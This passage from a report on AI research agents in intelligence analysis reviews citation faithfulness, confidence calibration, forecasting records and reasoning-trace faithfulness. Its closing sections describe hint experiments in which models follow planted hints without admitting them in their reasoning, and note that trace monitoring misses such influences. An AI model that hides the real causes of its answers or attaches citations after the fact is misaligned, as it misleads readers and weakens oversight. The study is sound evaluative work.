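| Deep research agent | DeepResearch Bench: citation accuracy | Deep FinResearch Bench: claims that the cited source supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Perplexity | 90.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 69.6 |
| Grok | 83.6 | 53.2 |

OpenAI's agent came last on the first test and first on the second, while Grok's score fell by 30 points. The material probably explains some of this, because financial reports consist largely of figures, and all four agents' cited sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones. So no single percentage describes how well a system cites, and a score on general research questions is a poor guide to how well it would cite sources for counts of missiles, for example. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

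A well-written report can still make claims that its sources don't support. Haque and colleagues also graded the reports for depth, coherence and other qualities, and Gemini's scored highest of the four. Yet the cited sources did not support 17 percent of its claims, and the checkers could not verify another 13 percent, typically because the link was inaccessible or led to a generic or changing page.

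A page can also support a claim and still be a bad source, so an AI report could score perfectly for support while relying entirely on anonymous posts. In Rao and colleagues' study, 18 percent of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the relevant passage and the reliability of the source. Intelligence reports use source descriptors to cover reliability.

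Amani and colleagues studied the pages that an AI retrieves but does not cite. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of the claims in answers were supported only by such pages. At least another 15 percent or so had no support in any retrieved page. These claims probably came from the models' parameters, and judges rated them the least accurate. If an intelligence agency withdrew a report and searched for products that cited it, the search would miss any product in which an AI had used a claim from the report without citing it.

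### The planting test

Amani and colleagues could show that an uncited page supported a claim, but not that the model had taken the claim from it. To find out whether a source influenced an answer, researchers have to change something and run the model again.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect.

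Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the answer first and only then search for documents to attach. Wallat and colleagues instead tested a model that had the documents before it wrote, which gave it a better chance of citing faithfully. This was Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. The test had four steps:

1. Give the model a question and five passages from Wikipedia, and collect its answer with citations.
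2. Take a short statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that statement.
3. Ask the question again with the altered document among the passages.
4. See whether the model now cites the altered document for the statement.

The added words carry no information of their own, so they should not affect the citations of a model that cites what it used. The model cited the altered document in 57 percent of cases when it had previously judged the document relevant but not cited it, in 55 percent when it had already cited the document for something else, and in 12 percent when the document was a random one.

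These percentages cover only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. The model could also attach several citations to one statement, so it may sometimes have added the altered document without dropping the original. The experiment also had no comparison run without the added words.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with such a comparison, allowing only one citation per sentence so that a new citation had to replace the old one. When asked who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

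Their measure subtracts the rate at which the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words added) − P(model cites the passage | no words added)

In the main version, the second term is zero. The researchers add words only to a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for the claim, so removing the words restores the original input, and the model, run without randomness, gives its original answer. The subtraction matters more when the model already cites the passage for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the model appears to cite it because of the added words in 79 to 90 percent of cases, but it cites the passage in 100 percent of cases without those words.

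Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. That training mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the attributable rate in percent. The first three question sets used Wikipedia passages, and the last used other web text.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
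|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training on correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, an increase of 3 points for R-Search on the last set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but could easily have missed one of 2 points. This is unsurprising, since the training compared the final answer with a reference answer and never penalized a wrong citation.

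Khan and Bhuyan describe the citations that moved as unfaithful, but the model may have been following instructions. They had instructed it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words it cited. They did not examine the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. The test also misses some unfaithful citations, because the model may have attached a citation after the fact even if that citation did not move. The rates are best read as showing how often four matching words were enough to redirect a citation.

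In intelligence files, this can happen without anyone planting words. If later reports repeat a sentence from a cable, a model that matches words may cite one of those reports instead of the cable. The citation would still pass a check of whether the source supports the claim.

### Inside one small model

The planting test examines a model only from the outside. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about the same size as Khan and Bhuyan's model, to see what makes it produce a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied the model's internal values from one run into the other, one place at a time, and measured whether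 the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

Many parts of the model contributed to its citations. Early in the process, citation depended on whether a name in the question, here Uganda, had already appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers strengthened the relevant parts by 20 percent, the model supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers were about as accurate as before.

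This suggests that the model may use one process to produce the answer and another, based partly on matching names, to determine whether to cite. That would also explain why a few planted words can move a citation. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not measure how far the two processes overlap. They mostly used single-fact questions with one document each.

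The evidence on whether models used the sources they cite is much more limited than the evidence on whether those sources exist and support the claims. The evidence on use comes from Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters, and from models with 7 or 8 billion. Larger and newer models may cite more faithfully, but a good score for correct answers or working links doesn't show that they do.

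### When the reader can open the source

For a single fact, a correct citation is enough for a reader who can open the source. If the shipping journal describes the dry dock, it makes no difference to that reader whether the model drew on the article or found it afterwards. An analyst who has read the article can cite the journal.

The reply is much weaker for a forecast. No document contains the fact that the navy will probably move its submarines in March, so a reader who opens the sources can confirm only the premises. Suppose a model produced the forecast first and then looked for passages that matched it. It might cite the port official and the new fuel lines but leave out a report that the navy had cut its fuel budget, because that report didn't match the forecast. A reader who opened every cited source would find each one real and accurately described, but would still have a one-sided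 view of the evidence.

The risk of post-rationalization depends partly on the age of the information. If a model correctly mentions fuel lines that appeared last week, it almost certainly got them from a retrieved document, even if it cites the wrong one. The risk is greater for background beliefs, such as how this navy usually behaves before a crisis. A model can learn those in training, base a forecast on them and then cite last week's satellite images as support.

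A correct endnote is also of limited help if Agency A later withdraws the port official's reports. It shows that the AI had access to the reports and that they agreed with the forecast, but not whether the forecast would have been different without them. To find that out, the analyst would have to remove the reports and run the model again.

Many readers of intelligence cannot open the sources, and those who can are unlikely to request 40 documents. They rely on the analyst having read the sources before citing them, and that reliance is misplaced if the analyst passes on an AI's endnotes without reading the documents they cite.

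## Statements of likelihood and confidence

An analyst who adopts a forecast from an AI draft also adopts its statements of likelihood and confidence, such as "probably" and "moderate confidence". These statements have no endnotes to check. The usual check is to compare many such statements with what happened, but this works much better for likelihood than for confidence.

### Two kinds of even chance

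An analyst who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 10,000 tosses can give heads an even chance with high confidence. If a stranger has bent a second coin and the analyst does not know which side the bend favors, the analyst would again give heads an even chance, but should have low confidence in the basis for the estimate.

The difference in confidence affects how much new evidence changes each estimate. If each coin now lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the estimate for the first coin hardly changes. For the bent coin, an analyst who began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely should raise the estimate to (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 67 percent. Analysts state low confidence to warn readers that the estimated likelihood could soon change.

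An analyst might give a "roughly even chance" that the navy will move its submarines because a well-placed source reports that the cabinet is split and will vote in March. More spying will not help much before the vote. Another analyst might give the same estimate because nobody has a source in the navy, in which case one intercepted order could settle the question. An official deciding whether to wait for more intelligence needs to know which reason is behind the estimate.

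For likelihood, ODNI requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages:

| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
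| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A product that mixes the two sets of terms must include a note that they mean the same thing. The scale gives percentages because readers interpret the words differently. *Value of Precision* (2017) reports that US military planners gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favorable. Even with the scale, a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means a 55 percent chance or an 80 percent chance.

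Directive 203 sets a scale for likelihood but not for confidence. It allows analysts to base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old or missing information. But the directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, so two analysts with the same evidence could choose different levels without breaking a rule.

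The ban on putting a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence is meant to keep readers from merging the two. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that the navy will probably move" may conclude that the move is about 90 percent likely. Separate sentences make this mistake less likely, though a reader can still take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. If an analyst makes ten judgments at 90 percent and seven prove correct, the analyst was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

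Ten judgments are weak evidence, though. An analyst who was right 90 percent of the time would still get seven or fewer out of ten about 7 percent of the time. The probability of the same analyst getting 70 or fewer out of 100 is below one in a million, so bad luck could not plausibly explain that result.

Researchers often measure the accuracy of probability judgments with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives each of ten events a 90 percent probability and seven happen, the score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50 percent every time. Saying 70 percent every time would have scored 0.21 and been perfectly calibrated.

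An analyst who always says 70 percent, and is right seven times in ten, doesn't help readers tell the right judgments from the wrong ones. Readers also need discrimination, which means higher figures for events that happen than for events that don't, or for right answers than for wrong ones. On the usual measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### How well intelligence analysts have done

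*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts determined what had happened.

The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always giving the overall frequency of the events. Discrimination was 0.94. When their figures were off, it was mainly because they were too cautious. For example, Mandel and Barnes calculated that a stated 75 percent should have been about 90.

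The analysts' underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other skeptical readers. They did not test this, but if they are right, it is a good reason to value the kind of review that intelligence agencies require.

The 1,514 scored forecasts made up only 39 percent of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. A quarter of the judgments explained past or current events, and another 15 percent were conditional, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely". Other forecasts used words too vague to score, such as "could", or had outcomes that the experts could not determine. Assigning the vague forecasts a probability of 50 percent would have worsened the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good result.

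Easy questions might explain the Canadian study's very good calibration. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, the best political experts predicted outcomes far less well, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn that the two groups may not be comparable. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up to the Canadian study, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason.

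So at least one office's likelihoods deserved to be taken seriously. Most intelligence organizations keep no record of how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

### Three ways to get a figure from a model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Another way is to ask the same question many times. The answers vary because the software usually selects tokens partly at random. If 16 of 20 runs predict that the navy will move, the figure is 80 percent. This figure measures how consistent the model's answers are. If the model learned a false claim in training, it may repeat it in all 20 runs, much as Curveball's 100 reports agreed with one another.

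The third way to estimate a model's confidence uses the probabilities it computes for each token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Forecasts are harder because the model could word the same forecast in many ways, so a low probability for one wording may mean only that other wordings were available. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model whether its own answer is true and using the probability of the token "true". People outside the company that developed a commercial model often can't see these probabilities.

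The three figures can differ. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Readers of a finished report see only the statements.

### How well the figures track accuracy

The best models can state their confidence about as accurately as a person on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer is too few for a reliable comparison. Five models did worse than 0.1875,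 the score for guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence.

Searching through documents is closer to an analyst's work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, built a collection of invented financial documents and had six models answer 41 questions from it, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol nearly always stated a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82 percent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. With irrelevant documents mixed in, its confidence in answers in the same range averaged 93.5, and 89 percent of them were right.

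Across the six models, 72 percent of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. The grading software had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and a provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50 percent. At that share, a reader who checked only the answers with a stated confidence below 80 would still miss about half of the errors.

Forecasts have been a harder test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Every model was overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 points for GPT-5.2 with its longest reasoning setting. Only Claude did better than giving every event a 40 percent chance, the overall rate at which the events happened. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that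 GPT-5 was worst calibrated on its lowest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning does not always make calibration worse.

A model's probability estimates can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, but it solved only nine problems, or 10 percent. The estimates still helped separate the problems it solved from those it didn't, with a discrimination of 0.71. It solved three of the eight problems it rated at 80 to 89 percent, and only about one in twenty of those it rated below 70 percent. Someone with limited time would do well to start with the problems the model rated highest, but ignore the percentages themselves.

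Token probabilities are not clearly better or worse than stated figures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the two for the same answers from five small open models. Discrimination averaged 0.70 for the stated figures. For the token probabilities, it averaged 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, changing what came before the answer clearly reversed which method looked better.

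*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined repeated sampling with stated confidence by taking the most common answer and averaging the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. This averaged confidence was off by a mean of 17.6 points for questions like those used in training and 30.5 points for others. Extra training in calibration cut these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points. Intelligence questions are often unlike anything in a training set, so the larger error in each pair is probably the better guide to them.

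Uncertainty estimates based on sampling or token probabilities miss some errors. If a country has two northern ports and the question does not specify which, a model may name the same one every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that both methods give low uncertainty estimates in such cases, while the stated confidence of some models does reflect the ambiguity.

### Longer reports and looser words

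An intelligence report contains many claims, and the chance that all of them are right can be much lower than the chance that any one is. If a forecast depends on ten steps and each is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent if the errors are independent (0.95¹⁰), but could be as high as 95 percent if the errors always occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than an estimate based only on how many steps they had taken. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

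This is hard to correct in complete reports. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) calls calibration largely infeasible for long, open-ended reports because they have no right answer to check their stated confidence against.

A model may also use likelihood terms differently from analysts. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's phrase "almost certain" corresponded to an average probability of 68 percent on a set of science questions, slightly below its "I think" at 71 percent. On ODNI's scale, "almost certain" starts at 95 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably use the official terms if an agency instructed it to, but that would not make its probability estimates accurate.

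### Whether any of this measures the basis

All these tests compare a figure with whether an answer was right, so they measure something close to likelihood. *Confidence over Time* (2026) states that "confidence" in this research conventionally means an estimate of whether one particular answer is correct. It distinguishes this from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, as with the fair coin, and from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance, as with the bent one. A model that gives "50 percent" for both coins could be perfectly calibrated without showing a reader which estimate was likely to change.

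*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring confidence in the basis for an answer. In the study, small open models searched Wikipedia and gave two confidence figures, one after the last search and one after writing the answer. The first, which the paper calls evidence confidence, was better calibrated.

They also examined a model's internal values to see what produced the second figure. For questions the model had answered wrongly, they replaced these values with the average from questions it had answered correctly. This raised the second figure by up to 0.36 on a single-digit scale when done at the point where the model had stated its evidence confidence, but by at most 0.07 when done at the end of the answer. The model seems to have based the second figure largely on the earlier one instead of assessing the answer afresh.

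Even evidence confidence differs from the confidence in a judgment's basis that Directive 203 requires, because Xu and colleagues scored both figures by whether the answer was correct and trained the models to improve that score. Researchers could test confidence in the basis by checking whether forecasts with "low confidence" change more than others when new reports arrive. Until a model passes such a test, "moderate confidence" in an AI draft is best treated as a phrase the analyst still has to justify from the sources.

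### How readers respond to confident explanations

Poorly calibrated words can do harm because readers pay attention to them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers themselves, so in that respect they are a fair stand-in for readers of intelligence.

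People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, typically about 60 to 115 words, than in short ones of about 25 to 35, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Deep research agents write reports of thousands of words, and if the effect extends to those, readers will trust them more because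 of their length, whether or not they are accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if people had seen only explanations whose wording matched the model's token probabilities. People's estimates of accuracy would have been more realistic, and they would have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own choice of answers would not have improved, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. An official who knows that a forecast is doubtful can still hedge against it, even without a better forecast.

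### A scored record in place of an explanation

People rely on weather forecasts without asking the forecaster for reasons, because they have seen many forecasts come true. If an AI's 80 percent forecasts came true 80 percent of the time, perhaps policymakers could rely on it in the same way and worry less about whether its explanations were faithful.

AI forecasters now have a record worth taking seriously. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of bots, which are language models with added software for research and forecasting. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 they led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The close result applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274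 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

A record of scored forecasts on similar questions, where one exists, is better evidence for a likelihood than any explanation. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who read an AI's explanations did little better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A Brier score depends only on the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so fluent prose cannot improve it. An agency that used AI to forecast hundreds of elections and troop movements a year, and scored every forecast, would learn more about the AI's accuracy than most agencies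 know about their analysts' accuracy.

A system's forecasting record on public questions may not carry over to secret ones. On ForecastBench, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is itself a good forecast. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore earn a respectable score by staying close to the price, but it would have no market price to follow on a question such as whether a foreign navy will secretly move its submarines.

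Many intelligence judgments are never scored, including the 40 percent of the Canadian judgments that were explanations or conditional forecasts. Some of the judgments policymakers most need are of these kinds, such as why a government is buying missiles or what it would do if attacked. An AI's good record of forecasting elections gives some, but not strong, reason to trust it on such questions.

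AI models also change faster than a track record can build up. An evaluator needs about 85 resolved forecasts at the 90 percent level to have a four in five chance of noticing that the predicted events happen only 80 percent of the time. The Canadian division produced roughly 220 scorable forecasts a year at all levels combined. An AI can make that many in an afternoon, but the evaluator still has to wait for the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists Metaculus Cup results in which Metaculus's bot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in summer and fall 2025 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by spring 2026.

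An agency could test each new model on old questions, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. The agency also can't assume that a successor is at least as good. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of the 15 models, which included Google's models from the previous generation. Analysts change jobs too, but the Canadian forecasts also went through managers and colleagues, so the record partly reflects the work of an office that continued after individual analysts left.

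A record also describes an average across many forecasts, but a reader has to act on a single one. A reader who had only the record would not know how far to lower an 80 percent forecast if the port official turned out to be lying.

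## Stated reasons and the causes of a judgment

If the port official turns out to be lying, a faithful explanation of the submarine forecast would show readers how much the forecast depended on him. But many reviewers would say they never needed such an explanation, because their job is to decide whether the evidence supports the forecast, not how the analyst reached it.

### Whether review needs the real causes

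Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at a claim from how they defend it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experimental results. On this view, the submarine forecast should be judged by the case for it, whether it came from an analyst weighing thirteen reports, an analyst's hunch, or a language model.

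The objection applies even to the case of the lying official. A reviewer who has the evidence can set the official's reports aside and work out what the remaining evidence supports, which doesn't depend on the analyst's psychology.

This is all true if the reviewer has all the relevant evidence and can follow every step. A reviewer with a map of the port and the dimensions of the submarines can check whether six would fit, regardless of who first did the calculation. Forecasts about foreign governments seldom meet both conditions.

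Suppose the navy is initially as likely to move as not, and ten independent reports bear on the question. Six are each twice as likely to turn up if the navy is about to move, and four are each twice as likely if it is not. Together they make the odds of a move 2⁶ to 2⁴, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A draft that cites only the six favorable reports seems to justify odds of 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. A reviewer who checks those reports will find them genuine and accurately described, but can't tell whether the draft is misleading without knowing how the six were chosen.

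An influence that nobody discloses is harder to catch. Given the same evidence, one careful analyst might put the probability of a move at 60 percent and another at 75, and a reviewer would probably accept either figure. An analyst's choice between them may depend on something other than the evidence, such as knowing that the agency's director has already told the president to expect a move. A reviewer could not detect this influence in a single report, because both figures are defensible. The same influence could raise the figure in each of a hundred reports, and every report would still pass review.

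The reviewer may also be unable to follow a step in the reasoning. A layman gives weight to a naval engineer's calculation because the engineer would have reached a different conclusion if the numbers had been different. If the engineer started from the conclusion, the calculation deserves no weight, but the layman can't tell the difference.

Faithfulness would not solve the competence problem by itself, because an explanation can be faithful to invalid reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models check another model's analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Of 34 analyses that human experts had found incorrect, the jury labeled only four incorrect. The jury unanimously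 accepted one analysis according to which hidden null characters would make a program underestimate the length of a text and write past the end of its memory. The human experts rejected it because the commands that copy the text stop at the same null character as the command that measures it.

So the objection succeeds for a reviewer with full access and the right expertise. It is much weaker for a policymaker, who has neither.

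### How well people know their own reasons

Readers who need faithful explanations may not always get them from human analysts. Psychologists have found that people are often honestly mistaken about why they did something.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly all denied it.

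In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who only heard about a situation gave much the same reasons for the participants' behavior as the participants themselves. They concluded that people often explain their own behavior the way they explain a stranger's, by naming a plausible cause. Such an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Critics of the stocking result include Newell and Shanks (2014), who argue in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. Shoppers who did this would tend to choose a pair on the right, but they would be correct to deny that position was their reason.

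Choice-blindness experiments avoid that problem, because the experimenter knows that the explanation cannot be accurate. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed the swap in at most about a quarter of cases. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

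In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of the statements that each person had rated in a survey of moral opinions, and 69 percent of people accepted at least one reversed position as their own. People produce faithful and unfaithful explanations with the same ease, so fluency and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. This does not prove that people explain their genuine choices wrongly.

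Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied this kind of research to intelligence in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He describes studies in which experts, including stock market analysts, judged many cases using the same set of factors. Researchers calculated how much each factor had affected the judgments, then compared the results with what the experts believed. The experts overestimated the importance of minor factors and underestimated how much they had relied on a few major ones. According to Heuer, this happens because people remember having considered each factor at some point, but do not notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at a time.

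An analyst who sincerely lists eight considerations behind a forecast may therefore have relied on only two. If the port official is one of the two, readers who assume all eight mattered will not lower the forecast enough when he turns out to be lying. Heuer's evidence also suggests that analysts cannot always tell which sources Directive 206 requires them to cite.

Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) argues that people who think aloud while solving a problem can reliably report what they are attending to, unlike people who explain themselves afterwards. An AI model's reasoning trace also comes before the answer, so one might expect it to be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards.

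### The hint experiment

Researchers test this by giving a model a reason that they know about and checking whether the model mentions it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
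4. Check whether the reasoning trace includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

The hint probably caused most of the switches, because nothing else in the question had changed. A few may be accidents, since any change in wording can alter a model's answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace was not evidence that the model had disclosed the hint. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints almost always, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2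 percent of its traces.

Both models are now old. The leading companies mostly do not release the full traces of their newest models, so the largest replication used open-weight models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 of them 498 questions with six types of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models mentioned the hint in about 70 percent of these cases on average, from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

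Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its rate rose from 39 to 75 percent. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of a mention, so the difference between 25 and 70 percent does not measure how much models improved in a year. The rate also depends heavily on how researchers grade the traces. For the professor hint, a Claude model that judged whether the answer depended on the hint gave a rate of 54 percent, while a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" gave 97 percent. Evidently, models often repeated the professor's opinion without presenting it as their reason.

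The differences between types of hint are more useful, because the same grader assessed them all.

| Hint | Share of changed answers in which the trace mentioned the hint as a reason |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
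| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

In the experiment, models were least likely to mention hints that came from an earlier answer or a professor's opinion, and these are the kinds of hints an intelligence agency would be most likely to supply by accident. An analyst's request may include last month's report, which already judged that the navy would move, or a remark that the deputy director expects it to. Either could influence an AI draft in much the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue about someone's preferences reaches the model, so a result for one kind of request may not hold for another.

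Someone who reads only a model's final text learns far less about what influenced it than someone who reads the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in another 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. So about two-thirds of the answers did not mention the hint. An agency that keeps only the final text of an AI draft loses most of the information about such influences.

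Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and concluded that monitoring their reasoning traces is not enough to catch hidden influences.

### Influences that nobody planted

The rates above show that a trace can omit a decisive reason. They do not measure how often ordinary traces are unfaithful, because most real questions do not contain a planted false hint.

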